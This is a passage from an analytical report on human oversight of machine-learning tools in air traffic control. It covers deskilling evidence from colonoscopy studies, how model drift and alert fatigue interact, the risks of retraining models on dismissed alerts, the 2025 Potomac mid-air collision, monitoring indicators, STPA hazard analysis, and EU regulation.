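The best-known evidence that AI can erode professional skill comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. At the end of 2021 they introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, which they then used on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI before and after the software arrived. In roughly the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of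 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the decline, that experience did not prevent it.

Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, proposed other causes. He pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits. The cause affects the remedy, because a reminder to search the whole bowel might restore a habit but not a lost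 skill, which needs practice.

The later patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, per examination in both periods, though with so few, a real change could have gone undetected.

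Three of the study's researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply printed beside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They also pointed out that randomised trials may overstate AI's benefit. The trials found that AI raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points compared with doctors working without it, but those doctors' unaided performance may already have declined if they used AI on other days. If it had dropped by six points, as in Poland, AI's gain over the doctors' original performance would be only about two points.

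The Norwegian study followed doctors before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but did not significantly help the more experienced ones. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level once the researchers allowed for differences in patients and other factors. This does not rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the more experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the final phase (one did only 14).

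Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline may therefore fade after people stop using the tool. An air traffic service could not rely on this recovery, because its controllers would have the tool on nearly every shift and lose it without notice. They would need their unaided skill in the first few minutes, before they had any chance to recover it.

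A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' unaided detection. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may naturally improve over that time, which could hide an effect of AI. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), reports that in examinations without AI, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often as in those with it, and also found more large adenomas. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. If so, a stable detection rate could hide a decline in the detection of dangerous growths.

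Learning with AI from the start does not necessarily produce weaker doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with computer-aided detection got better results in later colonoscopies. But the study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

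The evidence for lasting skill loss from AI is weak, and the evidence for a temporary decline rests mainly on one study. Controllers might lose more skill than the doctors who used polyp-detection software did, because those doctors still had to search the images themselves, while a trajectory predictor can take over the whole task of working out where aircraft will be.

### Keeping the fallback usable

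Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing some practice is not harmful in itself. When a tool reliably takes over a task, people can give their attention to other tasks. The loss becomes unsafe if the organisation still depends on the old skill when the tool fails. They recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it.

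Another approach is to limit what the software takes over. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe a prototype assistant called CODA. It can take on routine tasks when a controller is busy, and in its most active mode it starts them itself unless she vetoes them. Keeping aircraft apart is always her job, partly so that she doesn't lose the ability to monitor traffic. The design came from workshops with expert controllers, and the paper reports no test of whether it preserves their skills.

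Controllers can practise working without the tool in a simulator, where a missed conflict hurts nobody. The FAA is equipping 117 facilities with tower simulators, mainly to qualify controllers faster. But practising without the tool doesn't teach controllers how it fails. For that, they need sessions in which it stays on and is sometimes wrong, without anyone telling them when. Instructors would have to keep these errors fairly rare, because controllers who saw a wrong forecast every few minutes might learn to distrust the real system more than they should.

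## How the four risk factors affect one another

Gaube and colleagues list the risk factors side by side, but one of them can cause, worsen or hide another. The most worrying possibility is a chain of four steps:

1. A model drifts, or its data have a gap, and it gives more false alerts. The evidence for this is strong. T-TSAFE, for example, gave far more alerts without route and altitude data than with them.
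2. Operators respond to fewer true alerts. The evidence is mixed. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they got more of them, but the study of five air traffic facilities found no such effect.
3. The log records the dismissed alerts as wrong. Hospital studies show that many dismissed alerts were right, but nobody seems to have measured this for controllers.
4. Developers retrain the model on the log, and it stops giving alerts for some real events. An experiment in software development supports this step. For air traffic control it is conjecture.

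No study here follows one system through all four steps. Kopanitsa did not measure clinicians' trust in the four hospital systems or model how the predictions changed later outcome data. Kopanitsa also excluded any system that developers had retrained, so the last step could not occur.

### The 10,000-pair example after drift

The conflict alert system in the earlier example examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft a day, 20 of them in conflict. Suppose drift lowers its hit rate from 95% to 90% and raises its false alert rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. The system would then give about 168 alerts a day instead of 69. Only 18 of them would be true, so precision would fall from 28% to about 11%.

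Suppose also that controllers used to respond to 95% of true alerts and now respond to 85%.

| | Before drift | Drift only | Drift and weaker response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with an alert | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| Share of true alerts answered | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Conflicts acted on through the tool | 18.05 | 17.1 | 15.3 |
| Conflicts not acted on through the tool | 1.95 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

Drift alone explains 0.95 of the 2.75 additional conflicts, about a third. An engineer who replayed recorded traffic through the model would find only that third, because a replay doesn't include controllers. A supervisor who looked only at the controllers would find the rest, but might remind them to answer alerts when the real problem is that there are so many false ones.

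The response figures are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If controllers' response fell by only three points, as in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, about 3.4 conflicts a day would go unanswered, and drift alone would explain almost two thirds of the increase.

Controllers also find conflicts without the tool. If they overlook a fifth of the conflicts they don't act on in response to an alert, the number they miss altogether rises from about 0.4 to 0.9 a day. A fifth is probably too low for dismissed alerts, since a controller who has just decided that two aircraft are safe has little reason to look at them again.

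Drift can also reduce the number of alerts. Suppose the hit rate falls to 80% and the false alert rate to 0.2%. The system would give only 36 alerts a day, 44% of them true. Controllers might respond to 98% of the true alerts because they trust the system more, but 4.3 conflicts a day would still go unanswered, almost as many as in the noisy case. The alert count, precision and response rate would all have improved. The danger here is automation complacency, because controllers would have more reason to trust that no alert means no conflict when that had become less reliable.

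### When dismissals become training data

Developers have an incentive to learn from dismissed alerts because operators produce thousands of them during normal work, while expert review takes time and money. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "model feedback loop" for cases where a model's training data depend on decisions people made because of its earlier predictions.

Some systems already learn from users' past decisions on alerts. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* describes a model trained on one hospital's data to predict whether a physician will accept or reject a medication alert. Its developers hope to use it to make some alerts less intrusive. The hospital's records did not include the physicians' experience, so the model could not distinguish an expert's considered rejection from a beginner's mistake. In computer security, Ndichu and colleagues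 list analysts' past decisions among the typical inputs of filters that suppress alerts before anyone sees them.

A dismissal is often a poor label for whether an alert was false. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in American primary care by reviewing eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. The researchers considered only 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate. A developer who labelled all 496 alerts as false would therefore have been wrong about nearly a third, though that share is probably lower among clinicians who override less.

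The mislabelled alerts can be the important ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, cites a study that found 16.5 cases of actual or potential harm from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

*ConceptRM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when developers train a filter on such feedback. At a large internet company, an AI agent comments on programmers' code, and the programmers accept, reject or ignore each comment. When they are busy, they tend to ignore even good ones. The researchers trained a filter on about 75,000 examples of this feedback to block poor comments, then tested it on 1,000 comments that senior engineers had judged independently. The table adds d′ (higher is better).

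| Filter | Poor comments blocked | Good comments blocked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.0% | 12.8% | 0.64 |
| Trained on raw feedback | 73.0% | 34.8% | 1.00 |
| Trained on cleaned feedback | 48.2% | 13.0% | 1.08 |

The filter trained on raw feedback blocked more than a third of the good comments. But its d′ was almost as high as that of the filter trained on cleaned data, so it had learned from the raw feedback to tell good comments from poor ones. Its main fault was blocking too readily, and a stricter threshold for blocking might have prevented most of the damage. The company could detect the problem only because it had the engineers' judgements. If the researchers had tested the filter against the programmers' dismissals, many of the good comments it blocked would have counted as successes.

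The drifted conflict alert system shows how this could lead to missed conflicts. Suppose 126 of its 168 daily alerts concern aircraft that are about to level off, and six of the 126 are true. Controllers have learned to dismiss this kind of alert, and on average they answer only 3.6 of the six. They answer nearly all of the other 12 true alerts, so they still answer 85% of true alerts overall. In the log, only 2.9% of the levelling-off alerts appear useful, although 4.8% are true. If the developers retrain the system to withhold any kind of alert that appears useful in the log less than 4% of the time, it will withhold all 126, including the six true ones.

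The system would then give 42 alerts a day with a precision of 29%, slightly better than before the drift. It would also miss eight conflicts a day instead of two. If controllers dismiss every false alert, the share of alerts they dismiss would fall from 91% to 72%, so retraining would appear from the log to have cured the drift. With correct labels, the system would have kept the levelling-off alerts.

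### Safeguards against contaminated feedback

Requiring a filter to keep every alert that people once acted on helps only if they acted on the right ones. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) describe an AI agent that closes harmless alerts at a company's security operations centre. A language model repeatedly rewrites the agent's instructions based on analysts' daily decisions. The centre may use a new version only if, on 100 past alerts, the agent would have forwarded every one that the analysts had escalated. If the analysts had wrongly dismissed an attack, this test would count the agent as correct for closing it too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect the company's risk tolerance, not a universal truth.

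On later alerts, the agent forwarded every escalated alert in three of four scenarios and 81% of them in the fourth. One of the later test sets contained only five threats, too few to estimate the true miss rate reliably.

Two other features of the design affect contaminated feedback. Staff check a sample of the alerts the agent has closed, and a single missed threat starts a new round of learning. These checks can expose wrong labels if reviewers have time to judge each alert afresh, though a modest sample will usually miss rare events. Each round uses only the most recent decisions, which helps the agent keep up with changed conditions. But if fatigue has recently made analysts' decisions worse, the agent will learn from those decisions.

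Outcomes are an imperfect substitute for alert dismissals as training data, because operators' actions change the outcomes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that repeatedly refitting a risk score on such data can make it perform worse, even when the fitting method improves. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a safe update needs recent data on patients whom staff treated without the model.

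Air traffic services can hardly withhold conflict alerts to get such data, but they could combine the two kinds of label and count an alert as true if the controller acted on it or the aircraft lost separation. Of the 18 true alerts a day in the drifted example, this rule would mislabel only those that controllers dismissed and that did not end in a loss of separation, thanks to a pilot or luck. It would also count some false alerts as true because controllers followed them, but in training data that mistake is safer than labelling true alerts false.

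People can make the same error without machine learning if they raise a threshold because controllers keep dismissing the alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* took a better approach to medication alerts. It started from the expectation that frequently overridden alerts would be less relevant to patients, but used this only to choose 20 alerts for review, and then examined individual cases.

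### Losing true alerts without retraining

A simple mute function can also hide true alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. The model calculated a new score every 15 minutes, but staff did not see the scores. When the researchers assessed the predictions hour by hour, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

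Tuttle and colleagues then simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, as hospitals often do to reduce alert fatigue. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They think that patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alerts early in their stay, and that the muting then suppresses alerts nearer the onset. This was a simulation rather than a trial, and an early alert can still help if it makes a nurse watch the patient more closely. But if she dismisses it, muting removes the later alert that might have changed her mind.

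Ignoring alerts can also produce more of them. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* quotes a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which nurses ignored most alerts from a warning system. The software was set to repeat unanswered alerts, so it repeatedly went off for the same patients. The researchers concluded that "alert fatigue begets more alert fatigue", though their evidence for the effect on nurses was partly anecdotal. This loop can occur without model drift if the software repeats unanswered alerts.

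### The collision near Washington's Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), shows how alerts, workload and supervision can combine in an air traffic control tower.

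The NTSB attributed the accident first to the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to act on evidence of the danger. It also blamed heavy reliance on visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to keep clear of another aircraft by sight. The helicopter crew had said they could see the jet, and the controller had approved visual separation.

That controller was working two positions, one for aircraft using the runways and one for helicopters. The positions had been combined since 3:40 pm, although the tower's procedures normally called for separate positions at that hour and enough staff were available. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was responsible for 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters. In the last three minutes he made 7.7 radio transmissions a minute, up from about 4.5 earlier.

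The conflict alert sounded 26 seconds before the collision. The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter, and about six seconds after the alert began he asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but one of them pressed a transmit button at the same moment, and they did not hear "pass behind". He never issued a safety alert, which would have told the pilots where the other aircraft was and what to do. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision. Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, presented to a congressional committee, includes the NTSB's explanation that asking a short question took less mental effort than composing a safety alert.

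The conflict alert used three algorithms, rather than a learned model, to detect different kinds of conflict. It gave the same warning for all of them, so the controller had to judge how serious each one was. In the half hour before the accident, the alert was audible during 18 of his transmissions, though in some cases it was the same alert continuing. Controllers told investigators that they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths.

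The NTSB did not find that alert fatigue contributed to the collision. The agency warns in its report that frequent nuisance alerts "may desensitize controllers", and Wilson (2026) calls desensitisation a concern in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board. But the statement of probable cause doesn't mention it. The controller responded within six seconds, which is poor evidence that he ignored the alert. He remembered noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted his response.

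A data limitation may have made the alert less informative, because the software cannot detect visual separation. A former manager said the tower relied on pilots to use visual separation with helicopters "99% of the time". The missing information probably caused many of the tower's nuisance alerts, and this alert also involved two aircraft under visual separation. A real conflict would at first have looked to the controller much like the usual harmless case. This is an inference, not an NTSB finding.

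The supervisor could have separated the two positions. He had been supervising for more than two hours without a break, and the NTSB thinks he had become complacent and less alert. He later said that the tower had been handling one helicopter at a time, although the controller had up to five. Neither the tower's procedures nor the FAA's manuals gave him a tool for identifying and ranking risks during a shift. The NTSB concluded that such a tool would probably have helped him, and recommended that the FAA develop one. The tool would have to cover more than this report's four risk factors, because they don't include combined positions or the resulting workload.

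### When experience breaks the chain and when it hides drift

An experienced controller can interrupt the chain at several points. She may recognise a true alert among many false ones, find a conflict that the drifted system missed, or report that the system's forecasts have become worse. Only the report helps anyone else, because if she works around the problem without reporting it, traffic stays safe and the people responsible for the system don't learn that it needs repair.

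Controllers at Reagan airport had been working around problems for years. The facility that sent them traffic often left less space than agreed between arriving aircraft, so controllers made room by asking some pilots to use another runway, as they did with the jet in the accident. An operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work". Software that could have spaced the arrivals better had been in place for at least ten years, but the FAA had never activated it.

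In June 2022 an FAA inspection team found 33 violations by the afternoon of its first day of checks, and stopped the inspection to help the tower correct them. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had failed to recognise its inspection results as signs of wider traffic problems that controllers had to compensate for. The drift here was in working practices, not in a model, but controllers could also hide a model's decline by compensating for it.

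The example with drift shows how well experienced controllers could hide it. Suppose two facilities use the same system. Experienced controllers at the first overlook 10% of the conflicts they don't act on through the tool, and newer controllers at the second overlook 20%.

| Conflicts that get past everyone, per day | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced facility | 0.2 | 0.5 |
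| Newer facility | 0.4 | 0.9 |

After the drift, the experienced facility is only slightly worse than the newer one was before it. A manager comparing their safety records might therefore conclude that the experienced facility's system was working normally. If the facility's veterans then retired, the number would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the manager might blame their replacements for a fault that had been there for months.

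Long service does not guarantee relevant experience. The controller in the Washington accident had joined the FAA in 2016 but had qualified on the two combined positions only eight months earlier. His assistant had been with the agency since 2011, but she usually managed traffic flow. In the previous month she had spent 97 minutes in the assistant's position and none in the helicopter position. The NTSB found both qualified and current. It criticised the assistant for writing notes about helicopters when she should have been watching the traffic, but did not attribute this to lack of practice.

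Whether experience reveals drift or hides it depends largely on what the system records. If a controller rejects a forecast on screen and gives a reason, an engineer can look for a pattern in the rejections. If she turns an aircraft before the alert comes, or resolves the problem by radio, the log may contain no sign that the tool would have failed. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that both were common in the voice recordings they analysed, so the best controllers' corrections may be the least likely to reach the people who maintain the model.

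## Finding the risk factors in a working system

Controllers who correct a tool's mistakes without reporting them can hide its decline, so oversight personnel have to look for the risk factors deliberately. Gaube and colleagues suggest reviewing accuracy, error patterns, incident reports and changes in performance, but don't link these to particular risk factors.

### Indicators for each factor

The indicators in this table follow from the evidence on each factor. The intervals are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

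| Factor | Indicators | Data source | Who reads it | How often | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | Precision and share of conflicts caught on recent traffic; rejected forecasts by type of flight; changes in inputs | Replay, tool log, data feed | Safety engineers, developers | Inputs weekly, the rest monthly | Harmless changes in traffic; errors that controllers fix without rejecting the forecast |
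| Data limitations | Errors by aircraft type, season and weather; share of flights with missing or late inputs | Test records, data feed | Developers, experienced controllers | Before launch, then for each new site or use | Good averages; tests with the same gaps as the training data |
| Alert fatigue | Response time to alerts confirmed true; share of true alerts unanswered; alerts per operator per hour | Alert log, radar and voice recordings, expert review | Supervisors, safety engineers | Alert counts weekly, responses quarterly | Controllers who act before the alert; very few true alerts |
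| Controller experience | Recent hours in the sector; hours worked without the tool; faults noticed in simulator sessions | Rosters, tool log, simulator records | Supervisors, training staff | Hours with each roster, simulator twice a year | Long service; hours with hardly any traffic |

Average response time can hide missed alerts, because an unanswered alert has no response time and is left out of the average. Suppose controllers answer 95 of 100 true alerts, in five seconds on average. A year later they answer only 85 of 100, still in five seconds on average. The average is unchanged, but three times as many true alerts go unanswered. An analyst should therefore also report the share of true alerts that controllers answer in time for the pilot to turn, and count separately the cases in which controllers acted before the alert.

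Alerts per operator per hour are more informative when measured in the busiest hours at each position than when averaged over a whole facility, because the average can make the load look harmless. If 69 alerts a day are spread over ten positions for 16 hours, each controller gets an average of fewer than one every two hours, but 15 of them may reach one controller in a single stormy hour.

Hours worked without the tool are useful practice only if conflicts arise during them. A controller could work 40 hours without the tool's conflict predictions, all on quiet nights, and never have to spot a conflict. Supervisors can count the conflicts she resolved in those hours, or test her in a simulator.

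Each indicator also needs one named person to check it. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their oversight template for a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave problems for the other to handle.

### What logs leave out

Air traffic control systems log every action controllers take, including what they say to pilots and supervisors, according to Gaube and colleagues. But the logs don't include the reasons for those actions. Suppose controllers at one facility dismiss twice as many alerts as they did a year ago. The tool may have drifted, the controllers may have tired of its alerts, or new staff may not understand them.

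Running recorded traffic from both years through the current tool can test whether drift is the cause. If the tool's precision is about the same for both years, drift is unlikely. This test can't distinguish fatigue from inexperience.

An interviewer can ask controllers why they dismissed particular alerts, preferably while showing them a recording of the event from a few days earlier. Answers to general questions, like those in the West African survey, are less reliable. An observer in the control room can see workarounds that logs don't capture, such as tape over a loudspeaker, though people may behave better while someone is watching.

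Incident reports can explain a rare failure in detail but can't show how common it is. A rise in reports may even be good news if it happens because controllers have become more willing to write them.

Logs are more useful if they also record how the tool reached its predictions. Gaube and colleagues propose storing intermediate results, such as the wind estimate and the aircraft performance figures behind a trajectory prediction. If a prediction is wrong, an engineer can check whether the wind data were wrong or the model handled correct data badly. This works less well for a neural network that predicts future positions directly from past ones, because its intermediate numbers have no obvious meaning.

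That difficulty also affects accident investigation. For *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts on aviation safety or AI. One said that with AI it is "almost impossible to backtrack" to a cause. Another concern was that developers might release new versions before anyone had assessed how the last one performed in real use. The log should therefore record which version produced each output. Otherwise an analyst might average the results of a good version with those of a bad one and miss the difference.

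### Predicting errors from operators' behaviour

Interviews and observation take time, so it would help if a supervisor could tell from ordinary logs that an operator was about to make a mistake. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested this idea in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Ninety-two people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled three faults of increasing difficulty, the last with a flood of alarms. Each of four groups had different support, from a basic alarm system to an AI assistant. The researchers tried to predict from logs of participants' behaviour which runs would end in an error, such as a plant shutdown or a dangerously hot reactor.

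The researchers' best model classified 89.5% of runs correctly and caught 77.8% of the errors. However, about 72% of runs had no error, so always predicting success would have been right that often. Judging by the success rates they estimated for each fault, predicting an error in every run with the hardest fault and in no others would have been right about 82% of the time, so the rest of the model added only about seven percentage points.

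The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, ahead of which fault the operator faced. But the researchers counted alarms over the whole run, and an operator who handles a fault badly sets off more alarms, so the count is partly a result of the error. To warn a supervisor in time, a model would have to use data from only the first few minutes of a run, which the study did not test.

Reaction time, the delay before an operator took manual control, did not help to predict errors. In one of the models, longer response times were associated with fewer errors, probably because "response time" for the hardest fault measured how long the operator kept the reactor stable, so a longer time was better. An air traffic service that pooled response times from different kinds of alert could be misled in a similar way.

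Training and familiarity with the task did not improve the predictions either. This is weak evidence about experience, because most participants were students with similar backgrounds. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaires, operators' ratings of their workload and situational awareness did predict errors. But the model with questionnaires was right 84% of the time, compared with 86% for a similar model without them. Questionnaires are probably useful mainly for explaining problems rather than predicting them.

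The best model would also give many false warnings in a real control room, where errors are much rarer. It wrongly predicted an error in about 6% of the successful runs. If operators made an error in 1% of incidents, only about 12% of its warnings would be right, and supervisors could develop alert fatigue too. For now, such data are better for finding which situations cause trouble than for judging individual operators during a shift.

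### Working back from an unsafe action

Indicators reveal only problems that somebody thought to measure. A hazard analysis helps staff work out what else could go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis, a widely used method, staff go through a system part by part and identify how each could fail and what would follow. The method suits parts that either work or break. A drifted model is harder to analyze this way because it still runs exactly as its developers built it.

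Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from unsafe actions instead. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes its four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, list how each action could be unsafe, and look for the causes of those unsafe actions. STPA uses "controller" for any person or device that gives commands, but in the following example it still means an air traffic controller.

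Suppose an air traffic service wants to analyse a machine-learning tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to ten minutes ahead. The loss is a mid-air collision, and the hazard is two aircraft coming closer than the separation limit. The tool warns the controller, she instructs the pilots, and they steer the aircraft. Radar sends the new positions back to her and to the tool. A safety engineer reads the logs and can have the tool changed.

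An action can be unsafe in four ways, which *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists. Here they are for the controller's instruction to turn:

| How the instruction is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Two aircraft converge and she instructs neither |
| Given in the wrong situation | She turns an aircraft to avoid a conflict that was not real, and it crosses the path of another |
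| Wrong timing | She waits to see whether the warning clears, and the pilot has too little time to turn |
| Wrong duration | She leaves an aircraft on its new heading until it enters the next sector unannounced |

The analysts then ask why each case might happen. For the missing instruction, all four risk factors are possible causes:

| Why she gave no instruction | Risk factor | Possible safeguard |
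|---|---|---|
| The tool gave no warning because aircraft now descend earlier than in its training data | Model drift | Replay recent traffic every month and after each airspace change |
| The tool gave no warning because nobody had entered a clearance to climb that she gave by radio | Data limitation | Collect clearances automatically |
| The tool gave a warning, but she dismissed it because the last 30 had been useless | Alert fatigue | Reduce false alerts and track responses to true ones |
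| The tool gave no warning, and she was too new to the sector to recognise the danger | Controller experience | Train newcomers on the sector with the tool switched off |

A collision would probably need more than one of these causes, so the analysts should also look at combinations, such as a new controller being on duty when drift keeps the tool from issuing an alert.

They can apply the same steps to the safety engineer, whose action is to order a change to the tool. Controllers resolve the tool's missed conflicts by radio, so the conflicts don't appear in its log and he might not give that order. A simple way for controllers to report missed conflicts would be another safeguard. Developers could also make an unsafe change by retraining the model on alerts that tired controllers had wrongly dismissed. Because no part of the tool is broken, a part-by-part analysis could easily overlook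 both problems.

STPA also has limits. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of its use on systems with machine learning, found that every study treated a whole component as the smallest unit. With STPA, analysts can find that the model gives no warning for certain descents, but not what inside the model causes this. The survey proposes an extended method, DeepSTPA, to address this problem.

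The basic method also doesn't rank the unsafe actions it finds, and a long list may leave staff unsure where to begin. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) adds a ranking step and applies it to the operation of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft.

The analysis can also miss slow changes, because analysts normally repeat it after they alter the design, and drift and alert fatigue develop while the design stays the same. To catch them, a service would have to repeat the analysis on fixed dates or whenever an indicator changes sharply. The result also depends on who takes part. Developers working alone might not realise that controllers give many clearances by radio without entering them in the system, so their analysis would not cover missing clearances.

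### Who is required to look

Organisations don't always plan to look for these problems. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which 9% of AI healthcare tools had a surveillance plan. This figure doesn't measure how many hospitals monitor the models they use, because a hospital may monitor a tool that came without a plan or neglect one that came with a good plan.

The EU's AI Act will require some of this work for high-risk systems. It divides the duties between providers, who develop a system (or have it developed) and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work.

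| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, override it and stop it |
| 26, deployers | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it; monitor the system; report risks; keep its logs for at least six months |
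| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |

These duties cover drift better than alert fatigue. Article 72 requires providers to keep checking performance. Article 14 covers people relying too much on a system but doesn't mention people who have stopped responding to it. A deployer who kept logs for only the six-month minimum also could not compare one winter's alerts with the next.

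The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts job applications and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

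The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also made two changes that affect the risk factors. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The law narrows the term "safety component", which is part of the test for whether a system is high-risk. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so one intended solely to improve efficiency does not. The provider of a traffic-flow tool might argue that its purpose is efficiency, although a bad forecast could leave a controller with more aircraft than she can safely handle.

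Air traffic control is mostly regulated separately from the AI Act, under aviation's own safety law, Regulation 2018/1139. The Commission's overview mentions transport among the high-risk uses, but the relevant entry in Annex III covers road traffic, not air traffic. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, quotes a new paragraph under which certain aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". Aviation authorities remain responsible for enforcement. The high-risk requirements include risk management and human oversight, but not the duties of deployers or post-market monitoring, which are in other parts of the Act. Aviation's own rules will therefore have to specify how an air traffic service monitors a learned tool.

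EASA is still writing those rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the standards to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA extended its guidance to advanced automation, which may operate without a person present.

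Air navigation providers, which run air traffic control, have safety duties whether or not their tools use AI. Annex 19 to the international convention on civil aviation requires them to have a safety management system, with procedures for identifying hazards, assessing risks, monitoring safety and managing change. Hayes and Skogstad note that airlines and air traffic control came under these requirements before aircraft makers did. In the EU, Regulation 2017/373 also requires a provider to assess a change to its systems before introducing it, and to set criteria for checking afterwards that the service is still safe.

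A new model version would go through that assessment, but drift would not, because nobody proposes it as a change. The provider has to find it through routine monitoring. Staff can compare later results with the criteria set at launch if those include precision on replayed traffic and the share of true alerts answered. With only the number of accidents as a criterion, the tool could become much worse before anyone had grounds to act.

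Someone appointed to look for risk factors may still be unable or unwilling to reduce them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers are effective only if they can influence the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, have control over their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. An engineer who sees drift on a dashboard but can't get the tool restricted lacks influence. A manager whose bonus depends on short delays may not want to restrict it. The supervisor at Reagan airport had the power to act, but he may have known too little because he had no tool for identifying risks.

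## Rating the risks

After oversight personnel find possible problems, they have to decide how serious each one is and which to deal with first. To rate a risk factor, they need a scenario, a chain of events that leads from the factor to a particular harm, because the same factor can lead to different harms in different tools. Drift in a tool that forecasts delays may only waste time, while the same amount of drift in a tool that predicts conflicts could contribute to a collision.

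The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets the world's aviation standards. Its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) gives the example of a 15-knot wind, which helps aircraft take off and land if it blows straight down the runway but can push an aircraft off the side if it blows across. Staff can rate the danger of a crosswind during landings, but they can't sensibly rate "wind" in general.

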